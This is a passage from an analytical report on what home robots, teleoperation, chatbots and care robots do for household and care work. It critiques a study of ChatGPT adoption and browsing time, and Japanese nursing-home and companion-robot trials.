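Replacing the operator with software would stop a stranger from watching live, but images might still leave the house. Most of the robots in Physical Intelligence's October examples relied on models running on remote computers. A home robot that worked the same way would have to stream camera images to those computers to decide how to move. Families could reasonably ask for an obvious signal when an operator connects, rooms the robot can't enter, and recordings that are deleted after a short time by default.

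### What an hour of saved time costs

NEO's subscription costs $499 a month whether the robot works or not. If it replaces 10 hours of chores a month, each hour costs about $50. If it replaces 40 hours, each costs about $12. But the household also spends time on the robot, so the cost of an hour actually saved is

c = P / (H − S − T − R)

where P is the monthly price, H the hours of chores the household hands over, S the time spent supervising, T the time spent tidying beforehand and R the time spent redoing work. The table shows how quickly those extra minutes raise the cost. Its columns give the total of S, T and R for each hour of chores.

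| Chores handed over each month | No extra time | 15 minutes per hour | 30 minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $50 | $67 | $100 |
| 20 hours | $25 | $33 | $50 |
| 40 hours | $12 | $17 | $25 |

A man and a woman who did the average American hours of housework in 2025 would together have spent about 30 hours a month on interior cleaning and laundry. To take over 40 hours a month, a robot would have to do all of that and about a quarter of the cooking and washing up. Ten hours looks more realistic for a robot that can tidy, fold and wipe but not cook.

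Fixing failures could easily take more than 15 minutes per hour of chores. If a robot handled 40 hours of chores with Figure's success rate of 56 per cent, and the family had to redo every failed job from scratch, it would save 22 hours at about $22 per hour saved, not counting time spent supervising it. The true cost might be lower, because finishing a half-made bed takes less time than starting again, but a broken dish would raise it.

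Buying the robot for $20,000 is cheaper than subscribing only if it lasts more than 40 months. Spread over five years, the price is $333 a month, or about $33 an hour if the robot does 10 hours of chores a month, before repairs, electricity and interest. Early buyers would be betting that software updates will improve the robot and that a much better one won't appear in the second year.

Similarly, if Tau's robot takes twice as long as the customer would, a $30 hour-long session replaces only half an hour of the customer's own cleaning, so an hour saved costs $60. That may still be worth it to people who hate a particular chore. One of Tau's customers told Min that she didn't want to clean the toilet and was happy to wait while the robot did it.

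### Automation or remote work?

A robot that works by itself and one controlled by a distant operator may look the same to a family, but they have very different effects on the total amount of human work. Suppose a family hands over 10 hours of cleaning a month and spends one hour looking after the robot. If the robot is autonomous, human work falls from 10 hours to one. If an operator cleans through the robot at half the speed of a person in the room, the operator works 20 hours. The family still gains nine hours, but total human work rises from 10 hours to 21.

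Teleoperation therefore turns unpaid work into somebody else's paid work, as hiring a cleaner does. In Gronau's model, it would change the price of buying housework but not the family's own productivity at home. Because the operator can live anywhere, that price could fall a long way without any improvement in AI, which would affect both cleaners and operators.

NEO's price leaves little room for full teleoperation. An operator working at half speed would need 80 hours to do 40 hours of chores. Even if the robot cost nothing, $499 would cover only $6.24 per hour of the operator's time. A company could offer full teleoperation for a while with low-paid operators, customers who rarely used the robot, or investors willing to take the loss. To make money from heavy users in the long run, it would need robots that did most of the work alone.

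Tau plans to make its robots more autonomous as they learn from cleaning jobs, so today's operators are also producing training data for the software that may replace them. The change is likely to be gradual. An operator might first control every movement, then give spoken instructions like those in the air-fryer test, and later watch several robots and step in when one gets stuck. Operator minutes per finished chore would be a better measure of this progress than a demonstration video, and a company that charges a flat monthly fee has a strong reason to track them.

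## What has generative AI changed for households so far?

Chatbots have spread through homes much faster than robots, partly because people can try one without buying a new machine. More people use chatbots in their private lives than at work. The University of Iowa (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in December 2025. Among those familiar with generative AI, more than half had used it for personal activities and 35 per cent had used it at work.

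A chatbot can draft a complaint to the landlord, explain a tax form or plan a week of meals, but it can't do physical chores such as laundry. The most detailed evidence on how chatbots affect people's time comes from the web-browsing study by Blank and colleagues, which found that households that adopted ChatGPT spent more time on online leisure. The researchers conclude that the chatbot made useful tasks faster and so freed time for leisure. Their data offer only weak support for the claim that tasks got faster, and almost none for the claim that this freed time for leisure.

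### Who had tried ChatGPT

The study uses records from Comscore, a company that rewards households, often with free software, for letting it track what they do on their home computers. The table shows the percentage of American households that had ever opened ChatGPT on a tracked computer.

| Households | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
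| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Youngest group | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle age group | 11.3% | 21.0% |
| Oldest group | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues call this a widening "generative AI divide". The gap between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points. But low-income households nearly doubled their use in a year, and the ratio of high-income to low-income use fell from 1.7 to 1.5. The gap between the youngest and oldest households was more persistent. The youngest were more than twice as likely as the oldest to have tried ChatGPT in both years, while the middle age group had almost caught up with the youngest.

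Richer and younger people do more things online that a chatbot could help with, but this seems to explain only a small part of the income and age gaps. In a November 2025 draft, Blank and colleagues estimated that it explained 2 to 8 per cent of the income gap and 3 to 13 per cent of the age gap. In *The GenAI Divide* (Waikar, 2026), Blank points out that richer people have usually taken up new technology first.

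Use was still light in 2024, with ChatGPT accounting for 0.4 per cent of all browsing time at the end of the year. The records also leave out phones, so they miss some users. ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI in November 2026 that people now make a fifth as many web searches through ChatGPT as through Google.

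### How the study estimates cause and effect

The data cover more than 200,000 households from 2021 to 2024, and the main results use 42,886 of them. The researchers had a language model sort the 160,000 most visited websites by purpose. "Productive" sites include those for shopping, education, job search, health care and childcare. "Leisure" sites include Facebook, Twitch and ESPN. YouTube and Yahoo count as mixed. The labels are rough, since Google's search engine counts as productive whatever people search for, and it makes up a quarter of productive time.

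Comparing users with non-users would mislead. Somebody who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but the chatbot didn't cause the extra job-hunting. So the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences who adopts a technology and affects the outcome only through adoption. Their instrument is a household's "exposure", the share of its browsing time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites whose main activities a chatbot could largely do, such as Wikipedia, Quizlet and the job site Indeed.

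The method has three steps:

1. Compare households in the same age group, income group and metropolitan area, with allowance for the broad kinds of site they used. Those with exposure one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between households) were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024.
2. Compare how the same households' browsing changed between 2022 and 2024. Leisure browsing rose about 4 per cent more in the households with the higher exposure.
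3. Divide the second difference by the first. If higher exposure led only 2.5 more households in every hundred to adopt ChatGPT, and adoption is the only reason leisure rose, those few households must account for the whole increase.

The division gives a rise in leisure browsing of 151 log points, which means browsing is multiplied by about 4.5. The next table gives the main results as multiples, where 1.0 means no change. The 95 per cent ranges are calculated from the published coefficients and t-statistics. The last column shows the simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters, without the instrument.

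| Browsing time | Estimated effect of ChatGPT | 95% range | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 3.5 times | 1.3 to 9.5 | 1.7 times |
| Leisure | 4.5 times | 1.1 to 18.5 | 1.5 times |
| Productive | 1.0 times | 0.4 to 2.8 | 1.7 times |
| Mixed | 0.8 times | 0.2 to 2.6 | 1.5 times |

Leisure's share of browsing rose by 31 percentage points and the productive share fell by 21. These estimates are more precise than the multiples, and they are decent evidence that browsing shifted towards leisure. But the finding that productive time stayed "unchanged" is very imprecise, because the data are compatible with a fall of more than half or a doubling.

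### Was any time freed?

According to the main estimate, people did not spend less time on productive tasks. That time should have fallen if ChatGPT had freed time by speeding up those tasks. The total for productive tasks includes time spent on ChatGPT itself.

To see the size of the puzzle, suppose a household uses its computer for 10 hours a week, splits that time roughly as the average household in the panel did in 2021, and then changes its use as the study estimates.

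| Hours a week | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Mixed | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Leisure | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Advertising and other | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 10.0 | 14.6 |

Leisure's share rises from 15 to 46 per cent, which matches the reported 31 points. But the household now spends 4.6 more hours a week at the computer, and none of them came from productive browsing. (The estimate for all sites, a rise of 3.5 times, would imply far more extra hours. It doesn't fit the other estimates for a household with this mix, though its wide range does include the 1.5 times in the example.)

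The extra hours could have come from several places. If people watched films on a laptop instead of a television, or played games on a computer instead of a phone, the household has no more leisure than before. If the hours came from cooking or paperwork, the household gained leisure, and if they came from sleep or time with friends, it may be worse off. The study's data don't show where the hours came from. Stanford (2026) nevertheless reported that ChatGPT users spent their free time "posting on Instagram, watching Netflix, or relaxing with friends". Browsing records can't detect time spent relaxing with friends, and the share of time on social media showed no significant change. Games were the only leisure category with a clear increase.

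In UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*, Gregor Schubert, one of the researchers, suggests that people spend longer online because time there "becomes more attractive". He would expect them to spend at least some of the extra time on productive browsing. Since they didn't, he infers that they got more done in the same amount of productive browsing. That is possible, and it corresponds to a demand elasticity close to 1, at which a better tool leaves hours unchanged. In that case, households gain better holiday plans or a finished tax return, but no extra free time.

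The earlier draft makes the interpretation harder to trust. In that draft, Blank and colleagues reported that productive browsing fell and total browsing barely changed, as would be expected if AI had freed up time. By March 2026, after changes that included a different base period and comparison of years, the results showed flat productive browsing and a sharp rise in total browsing, but the explanation was the same.

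### How the model turns minutes into productivity

The study's best-known number is an efficiency gain of 76 to 176 per cent in productive online tasks. Nobody measured how many tasks households finished. The figure comes from a model of how people divide their time online, and its main equation has the same form as the one for hours of housework:

ln h = constant + (η − 1) ln A − η ln w

Here h is time spent on an activity, A is what an hour of it produces, w is the value of an hour online and η is the elasticity for that activity. The researchers used rainy weather to measure how productive and leisure browsing respond when people have more time online for an unrelated reason. When rain raised total browsing by 10 per cent, productive browsing rose by about 9.3 per cent and leisure browsing by 13.7 per cent. The ratio of the productive increase to the leisure increase, 0.68, is also the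 ratio of the two elasticities.

The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Leisure browsing rose by 1.51 in logarithms. If ChatGPT didn't make leisure itself any better, the model can explain this only by a fall in w, meaning that households had time to spare.
2. The same fall in w should have raised productive browsing by 0.68 × 1.51, or 1.02, which is nearly a tripling.
3. Productive browsing actually rose by 0.01. The model attributes the missing 1.01 to greater efficiency, because people who finish a task faster need less time for it.

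An increase of 1.01 in the logarithm is a rise of 176 per cent. The lower figure of 76 per cent comes from assuming that ChatGPT also improved leisure browsing, half as much as it improved productive browsing.

However, neither figure is the increase in A, because the missing 1.01 equals (1 − η) ln A, which the study calls a "scaled" gain. Dividing by 1 − η gives ln A. At the study's preferred midpoint, η for productive browsing is 0.84, so the divisor is 0.16. The upper figure then implies that an hour of productive browsing yields about 520 times as much as before, and the lower figure about 32 times. At the lowest elasticity the researchers consider, the result is about 24 times.

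The numbers are so large because, with an elasticity of 0.84, doubling efficiency cuts the time people spend by only 11 per cent, so it takes an enormous gain in efficiency to explain a large gap in time. In an example from Blank and colleagues, finding out how to fix a leaking tap might once have taken 20 to 30 minutes of reading forums and watching videos, and now takes under two minutes with ChatGPT. That is perhaps a 15-fold gain on a task that suits a chatbot very well, so an average 32-fold gain across everything from shopping to schoolwork isn't credible.

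So most summaries of the study are wrong to read the 76–176 per cent as a measure of how much faster people work. The implied gains more likely come from misinterpreting the extra leisure, because the model assumes that technology changed but people's tastes did not. If a family moved its television-watching to a laptop, its leisure browsing would rise while its productive browsing stayed flat, and the model would count this as a productivity gain from AI. In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert (2026) accepts that "the right assumptions here can be debated" but argues that nearly all of them imply large gains. They do, but only because they all start from the same estimate of extra leisure.

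### Could something else explain the extra leisure?

The estimate depends on the assumption that exposure affects leisure only through ChatGPT. Some evidence supports this. Leisure browsing followed similar trends in households with high and low exposure in the year before ChatGPT's release, and diverged mainly in 2024, when adoption also grew fastest.

But many of the sites that create high exposure are for schoolwork. Besides Wikipedia and Quizlet, the top of the list includes the homework platform MathXL and the textbook publisher W. W. Norton. A teenager who did a lot of homework on the family computer in 2021 might have finished school by 2024 and started using the same computer for games. That household would show high exposure, flat or falling productive browsing and much more leisure, whether or not anyone used a chatbot. The study controls for the age of the head of the household,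 but that is a poor guide to whether a teenager lives there. It also controls for use of broad types of site, which should remove part of this problem because it compares households that used education sites to a similar extent. The flat trend in 2022 doesn't rule out this explanation, since the teenagers may have finished school a year or two later.

Leaving out phone use also inflates the result. If exposure made households 5 percentage points more likely to use ChatGPT on any device, rather than the 2.5 points seen on home computers, the same 4 per cent of extra leisure would come from twice as many adopters. The estimated effect would drop from 4.5 times to about 2.1 times.

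The estimates for smaller groups give further reason for caution. Among low-income households, the calculation implies that ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by more than 90. For middle- and high-income households, the estimates are a factor of about two and are not statistically significant. An effect of 90 times is not credible, so for low-income households at least, the instrument must be capturing something other than the effect of ChatGPT, or mostly noise.

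Without the instrument, adopters' productive browsing rose more than their leisure browsing. That doesn't refute the main result, because this comparison may pick up whatever led people to adopt AI, as with the job-hunter who needed cover letters. But the evidence for a shift towards leisure depends on the instrument being valid.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used a different method on data from the same company. They followed 2,041 households that took up chatbots in late 2022 and 2023, comparing early adopters with later ones. Visits to education sites fell, but visits to social media didn't change significantly. The study counted page requests instead of minutes, and it covered ChatGPT's first year, when the later study also found little change in leisure. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other, but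 this one doesn't independently support a leisure boom.

### Less searching, more checking?

The studies agree much more closely about search engine use. Padilla and colleagues found that adopters' searches fell gradually and were more than 20 per cent lower after about 20 weeks. They searched less for information but still used search engines to reach particular sites. In newer data, from October 2024 to July 2025, Shi and colleagues found that searches rose briefly when a household started using ChatGPT, but were about 39 per cent below their earlier level 20 to 30 weeks later.

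Households choose when to start using a chatbot, so some of that fall may have other causes. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied what happened after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They found no detectable overall change in conventional searches among existing users who gained the feature, but those who had searched relatively little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 36 per cent.

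If each of those searches, with the reading that followed, took five minutes, 3.7 fewer searches would save under 20 minutes a week, minus the time spent with the chatbot. That would be far less than the 4.6 extra hours in the example above. Heavy users may save much more, and so may people who now hand whole tasks to AI agents, a use that none of these studies covers.

People may spend some of the time they save with chatbots on checking the answers. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used browser software to record the browsing of 308 Americans in 2025. Most chatbot use took place in the same session as a conventional search. Chatbot users visited an average of 20.8 sites in sessions that combined the two, compared with 17.1 in sessions with search alone, and the combined sessions also lasted longer. When people switched from one tool to the other and didn't switch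 back, 40 per cent of the switches were from the chatbot to the search engine.

A person might make that move to verify an answer, or to buy the dishwasher the chatbot recommended. People also probably use both tools for harder questions, which would take longer anyway. The study therefore can't show how much of the extra browsing was checking, but it is evidence against the idea that one quick question usually replaces an evening of research.

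The time an assistant saves on a task is

saving = M − P − C − qR

where M is how long the task takes without AI, P the time spent prompting and reading, C the time spent checking, q the chance that an error gets through and R the time it takes to put right. For the leaking tap, M might be 25 minutes and P two, and the household soon learns whether the tap still drips. For a question about whether two of a grandmother's medicines are safe together, P is just as small, but a sensible person would still ring the pharmacist. If the call takes as long as it would have without the chatbot, the chatbot has saved nothing, although it may have helped the caller ask a better question.

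### How much of this is unpaid work?

"Productive" browsing overlaps less with unpaid work than the term suggests. In the half-hour windows around ChatGPT use, 80 per cent of browsing time went to productive sites. But about half of the 30 sites most over-represented in those windows were for education, such as Canvas, Quizlet and Pearson, and others were for job-hunting or programming. Study does not count as unpaid work under the third-person test, and job-hunting is not housework or care.

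Sites for ordinary household business took up a smaller share of browsing around ChatGPT use than of comparable browsing by households that never used it. This was true of Amazon, eBay, Walmart and Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, even though Waikar gives TurboTax as an example of a site that people use alongside ChatGPT. The chatbot may have answered questions that would otherwise have taken people to Intuit's site, as seems to have happened with Wikipedia. It is unlikely to have replaced visits to shopping sites in this way, since in 2024 people still had to visit a shop's website to buy anything.

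People also spend limited time on the tasks best suited to a chatbot. Software that did all the household organisation and planning recorded in Americans' time diaries would save each person about an hour a week, plus any planning time the diaries miss.

### Parents and family carers

The Comscore records identify computers, not people, so they can't show whether a parent or a child was asking the questions. If a 12-year-old asks ChatGPT to explain fractions, a parent may be spared half an hour of helping with homework. The records would show the child's productive browsing but not the parent's saved time, which is offline. Some of the freed time that the study looks for may be parents' time saved in this way. The child may also learn less, or get a wrong explanation that a parent then has to correct.

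For parents, reducing the mental load matters more than saving typing. A chatbot that only responds to questions can help with planning and deciding, for example by turning a school's three-page letter into a list of dates or suggesting a packed lunch without nuts. Somebody still has to notice that the letter came, ask about it and make sure the dates reach the calendar. An assistant with access to the family's email and calendar could do some of the noticing too. But a parent who has to check every evening that it hasn't missed anything is now supervising the assistant instead of remembering things. The load becomes lighter only when the assistant is reliable enough that the parent can stop thinking about the task.

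People who look after an ageing relative face similar paperwork, along with medical questions where a mistake can do harm. Software can explain a diagnosis, draft an appeal to an insurer or answer a worried carer's questions at night. It can't do physical tasks such as helping someone out of the bath, and better information does little to shorten the hours a carer spends on companionship or on call. A chatbot could make a carer less anxious without saving any time, or save an hour of phone calls but leave the carer worrying about whether its advice was right. A trial would need to measure both time and strain, and to check the advice, because otherwise confident mistakes could be counted as support. Low uptake is another obstacle, because many people who care for a husband or wife are old themselves, and only about one in ten of the oldest households had tried ChatGPT on a home computer by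 the end of 2024.

Talking toys and AI companions are meant to keep a child busy for half an hour. Television already does this, though a parent who cooks while a child watches cartoons is still doing secondary childcare. A toy that holds a conversation might occupy the child for longer, so the parent can finish a chore without interruption. But it can't catch a toddler who climbs on a chair, and because it makes up its replies during the conversation, a parent can't vet them in advance as they could a film. A careful parent would still have to stay close enough to hear both the child and the toy.

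## Do robots help in the care of older people?

Some care robots help with physical tasks such as lifting, and others watch for falls or keep people company. Most of the research on them comes from nursing homes, where paid staff do the work. Japanese nursing homes that use more robots tend to have more staff and to restrain residents less, although the robots may not be the reason. Trials of companion robots have found small benefits, mostly during the sessions. There is very little research on whether these robots help relatives who provide unpaid care.

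### What counts as a care robot

Japan has some of the most detailed evidence, partly because its government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040 and has promoted robots as one remedy. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of 857 Japanese nursing homes had each type of robot in 2017.

| Job | What the machines do | Homes with at least one |
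|---|---|---|
| Lifting and transfer | Help staff move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair; staff wear some of them | 7.7% |
| Mobility | Help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet | 5.3% |
| Monitoring | Alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, falls or needs help | 14.9% |
| Company | Comfort residents and interact with them | 2.8% |

About a quarter of the nursing homes had a robot, which Japan's economy ministry defines as a machine that senses something, makes a decision and takes a physical action. The most common type in these figures is a camera or a sensor pad on the bed. Findings that "robots" helped nursing homes are therefore mostly about monitoring alarms rather than humanoids.

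The Japanese government has subsidised the development of care robots since 2013. In 2015 it also began giving the 47 prefectures, or regional governments, money for care services, which they could use to help nursing homes buy robots. In 2017 a prefecture typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. The limit rose to 300,000 yen in 2018, and by 2019 all but four prefectures offered a subsidy. The central government set aside another 5.3 billion yen in 2016, up to 3 million yen per care facility.

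One aim of the policy was to protect workers' backs. In a government survey, 14 per cent of people who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason. The pay is also poor. Care workers paid by the hour earned an average of 965 yen in 2017, when the minimum wage was 902 yen.

### Staffing and quality of care, 2020 to 2022

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) used surveys of Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022 to examine how the robots in each home were related to its staffing and quality of care. Homes with more robots had slightly more employees and lost fewer of them.

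In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the three researchers report that a 10 per cent increase in robots was associated with a 0.24 per cent increase in employment. Homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. Most of the extra staff were non-regular workers, who often work part-time and get fewer benefits. In Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention*, Lee says that homes with robots had less demand for experienced workers.

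Robots also took over a growing share of lifting, mobility and communication tasks, and staff focused more on what Lee and colleagues call "human touch" tasks. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position. Monitoring could plausibly contribute to both results. If an alarm sounds when a resident tries to get up, staff have less reason to restrain that person in bed, and staff who make fewer rounds have more time to turn people over.

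Some of the reported effects are large. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) summarises a working-paper version of the study, in which pressure ulcers dropped by 26 per cent and night-time falls by 7 per cent. The summary doesn't give the increase in robots associated with these reductions, so it is hard to tell how much a home would gain from buying one more robot.

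Mobility robots, by contrast, were associated with more falls. The researchers suggest that frail residents can get into trouble when they use new technology to move around. The robots might still be worth using, since the extra falls could come from residents walking more. Someone who walks to the dining room has more chances to fall than someone who stays in a chair all day. Counting falls per hour of walking would help show whether the robots are dangerous or the residents are more active.

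All of these results are associations. A home with a new and better manager might buy robots, retrain its staff and cut back on restraints in the same year. The 2017 data give some reason to suspect this, because 59 per cent of homes with robots were trying to raise wages to keep staff, compared with 45 per cent of the others. The pandemic also began between the two surveys and changed staffing and care, though the researchers tried to allow for it.

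### Using subsidies to test cause and effect

Eggleston and colleagues tried to estimate how robots affected staffing by using an instrumental variable, the same method as in the study of ChatGPT and web browsing. Their instrument was the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017, divided by its number of nursing homes. This ratio averaged 0.21, and the highest was 1.16. One more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had any robot by 43 percentage points. The method assumes that the plans affected staffing only by leading homes to get robots.

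The table shows these results alongside a simple comparison of homes with and without robots, adjusted for the same characteristics. The percentages and ranges are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors. The percentages are higher than the study's own figures of 28 per cent for care workers and 39 per cent for nurses because the study reports changes in logarithms as percentages without converting them.

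| Outcome | Simple comparison | Estimated effect of having robots | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% | +32% | +14% to +53% |
| Nurses | +7% | +47% | +15% to +88% |
| All employees | +6% | +29% | +5% to +59% |
| Manager sees staff retention as a problem | −2 points | −26 points | −50 to −2 points |

The staffing estimates are implausibly large. An average home had 42 care workers, so a 32 per cent rise means about 13 more people. In the later surveys, doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with only about one more care worker. It is hard to believe that a bed sensor with a $1,000 subsidy leads a home to hire 13 people, particularly as the study found no significant effect on the revenue from which the home would have to pay them.

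Part-time work may explain some of the puzzle. All the growth was among non-regular staff. If a home splits one 40-hour job into two 20-hour jobs, it has one more employee but provides no more care. The survey didn't record hours, and the researchers accept that total staff time may not have changed. The estimate for regular care workers was a 7 per cent fall, but it is so imprecise that the true figure could be a fall of more than a quarter.

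The instrument also has a weakness, because municipalities started the planning process by asking nursing homes which robots they intended to buy. If homes in some prefectures were more ambitious, and planned to hire staff as well as buy robots, the estimated effect of the robots would include the effects of that ambition. Eggleston and colleagues respond that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets. That eases the concern about local shortages of workers, but it doesn't rule out differences in the homes' own plans.

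The estimated effect on the total number of care workers also depends on whether the researchers adjust for the number of residents at each level of need. Without that adjustment, the effect is close to zero. Adjusting is sensible, since a home with more residents needs more staff. But the increase in non-regular care workers appears either way, so the study is better evidence that robots changed the kind of contract workers had than that they increased the number of workers.

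The finding on retention is based on managers' opinions. Managers were less likely to call retention a problem where robots were used, but the share of care workers who left did not fall significantly.

### What happened to nurses' wages?

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), an earlier version of the subsidy study, used the same 2017 survey and got the same staffing estimates. But it also found, and reported in its abstract, that robots cut regular nurses' monthly wages by about 22 per cent. Robots also reduced the share of revenue that homes spent on wages by 7.7 percentage points.

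The 2026 version leaves both results out of its main text. An appendix still includes an estimate for nurses on monthly pay, which works out at a fall in pay of about 24 per cent. The researchers suggest that nurses work fewer night shifts because monitoring robots replace some of their night rounds, or that more nurses chose shorter hours. A nurse might welcome either change or badly miss the money. Without data on hours, nobody can tell whether pay per hour fell.

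The wage result is as doubtful as the staffing result because both rely on the same instrument. Homes with and without robots paid nurses almost the same on average. But a reader who accepts that robots increased staffing has no good reason to ignore the finding on pay.

The article appeared in *Health Affairs Review* in August 2026. Stanford University's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center announced it under the headline *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, which goes further than the evidence. The 2017 survey did not measure quality of care in any detail, and support for the claim about care quality comes mainly from associations in the later surveys.

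### A robotic seal and a plush toy

Companion robots are easier to test than lifting machines because researchers can hand them out at random. The best known is PARO, a robotic baby seal that weighs about as much as a newborn. It moves its flippers, opens its eyes and makes noises in response to touch and sound.

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of PARO, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities, which were randomly assigned to three groups. In nine facilities, residents had PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten, they had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and in the other nine they had their usual care. The switched-off seal is a useful comparison because a visit and something soft to hold might cheer a person up without any robotics.

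The table shows the results after ten weeks, measured in standard deviations. On the study's scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.6 is a medium one.

| Outcome | PARO against plush toy | PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | not applicable |
| Talking | 0.29 | not applicable |
| Pleasure | no significant difference | 0.20 |
| Less agitation, on video | no significant difference | 0.12 |
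| Agitation, as rated by staff | no significant difference | no significant difference |

PARO, a robotic seal, held people's attention better than a soft toy, but the trial gives no good evidence that it made them happier or calmer than the toy did. A care home that mainly wants to comfort residents could reasonably try soft toys first.

The benefits may also have been brief. For each video score, the researchers subtracted a resident's behaviour in the 15 minutes before a session from their behaviour during it. The score therefore captures what changed while the person had the seal. The staff ratings covered the previous two weeks, and those showed no difference between the groups. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the groups did not differ significantly in anger or anxiety either. (Halfway through the trial, residents with PARO had shown slightly more anger than those in the other two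 groups, although with so many comparisons this may be chance.)

PARO may help least with the residents who are hardest to look after. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for people with dementia and their carers, describes an analysis in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO. The analysis recommended using PARO only for people with low to moderate agitation.

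Other reviews are more positive. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* found seven studies in which PARO had significant benefits for wellbeing, including less loneliness and better mood. But a count of significant results doesn't show how large the benefits were or whether a toy would have produced them too.

### Two weeks with Pepper

Pepper is a four-foot-tall humanoid robot that can hold a conversation, play music and videos, and call relatives. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested it in care homes in England and Japan. Twelve residents had a Pepper with software tailored to their culture, eleven had one with less tailored software, and ten had no robot. Those with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks.

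Emotional wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 79 to 82 among residents who had either robot and fell from 83 to 68 among those without one. The difference was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the fall in the group without a robot. Scores in that group also became much more spread out, so a few unhappy people may account for most of the fall. The researchers say some residents may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot. Loneliness and physical health did not change significantly.

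The trial compared 12 outcomes between residents with and without a robot and found a significant difference only in emotional wellbeing. Even if the robot had no effect, 12 unrelated tests would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The chance is lower here because the outcomes overlap, but one positive result from 33 people is still weak evidence.

Other features of the trial limit what it can show about everyday care. Researchers watched every session by camera from nearby and stepped in when something went wrong, so the trial didn't test how Pepper would work unsupervised. The project's partners included SoftBank Robotics, which makes Pepper, and the company that owned most of the English homes. The trial ended after two weeks, with no follow-up.

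### When robots make work for staff

A nursing home can own a robot without getting much use from it. The anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork on care robots in Japan for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. He found that the robots took up staff time and that staff often put them away.

Other evidence from Japan fits his account. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a case study in a nursing home, cites a report that about half of the facilities with robotic care equipment were not using it effectively. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* describes a survey of 311 care facilities. Of these, 52 per cent used sliding boards, which help staff move a person from bed to chair, and under 3 per cent used wearable lifting suits. Sliding boards need no battery, and a worker can learn to use one in minutes. Nearly two-thirds of the facilities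 lacked adequate manuals.

Care workers might leave a lifting machine unused if it takes too long to fetch. Suppose that two workers take four minutes to move a resident by hand, which uses eight minutes of staff time. With a machine, one worker can do it alone in six minutes, saving two minutes of staff time. But if that worker first spends three minutes fetching the machine from another floor, the total is nine minutes, one more than moving the resident by hand. Using the machine may still be worthwhile because it spares two people's backs, but a worker with five residents waiting for breakfast may not think so.

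In a government pilot in 40 Japanese nursing homes, staff reported that lifting machines took time to use but made transfers safer and improved communication with residents. The pilot also found that with monitoring robots, one worker could sometimes give help that had previously needed several, but the task did not get faster.

Managers also seem more positive about monitoring robots than the workers who use them are. In a survey that Eggleston and colleagues ran in 2020, 72 per cent of managers agreed that the robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey, 42 per cent of workers who had used such robots found that the robots reduced the psychological burden, and 32 per cent said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. The questions were different, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

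The extra work can affect care as well. *Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a review of ways to keep health staff in their jobs, describes a study in which nurses who put more effort into keeping robots running felt more pressed for time and missed more care tasks. In another study it describes, nurses who felt that robots let them concentrate on their main work were more satisfied with their jobs. Both findings are correlations, and both could be true of the same hospital if some of its robots are reliable and others are not.

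Companion robots need attention themselves. In the interviews for *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care*, staff said residents were often reluctant to share a robot pet. One resident would not let anyone else have the robotic cat, and the home was trying to get more of them. Staff disagreed about how much the pets helped them in their work.

In other cases, the resident benefits more than the worker. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* reports that nursing-home residents with severe care needs spent time in more places when staff used Resyone, a device for getting people out of bed. Staff reported only slight improvements in physical strain and in the number of people needed for a lift. Getting out of the bedroom may matter far more to residents than whether the device saves staff time.

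The type of robot may help explain why Wright's fieldwork and the nursing-home surveys differ. A bed sensor works all night without anyone fetching it, and monitoring robots had the strongest links with staffing and less use of restraints. Lifting machines and companion robots need someone to bring them, set them up and often stay. Surveys that count robots also don't separate those in use from those left in a cupboard, so the average robot in use may do more good than the average robot a home owns.

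### Do any of these results apply to family carers?

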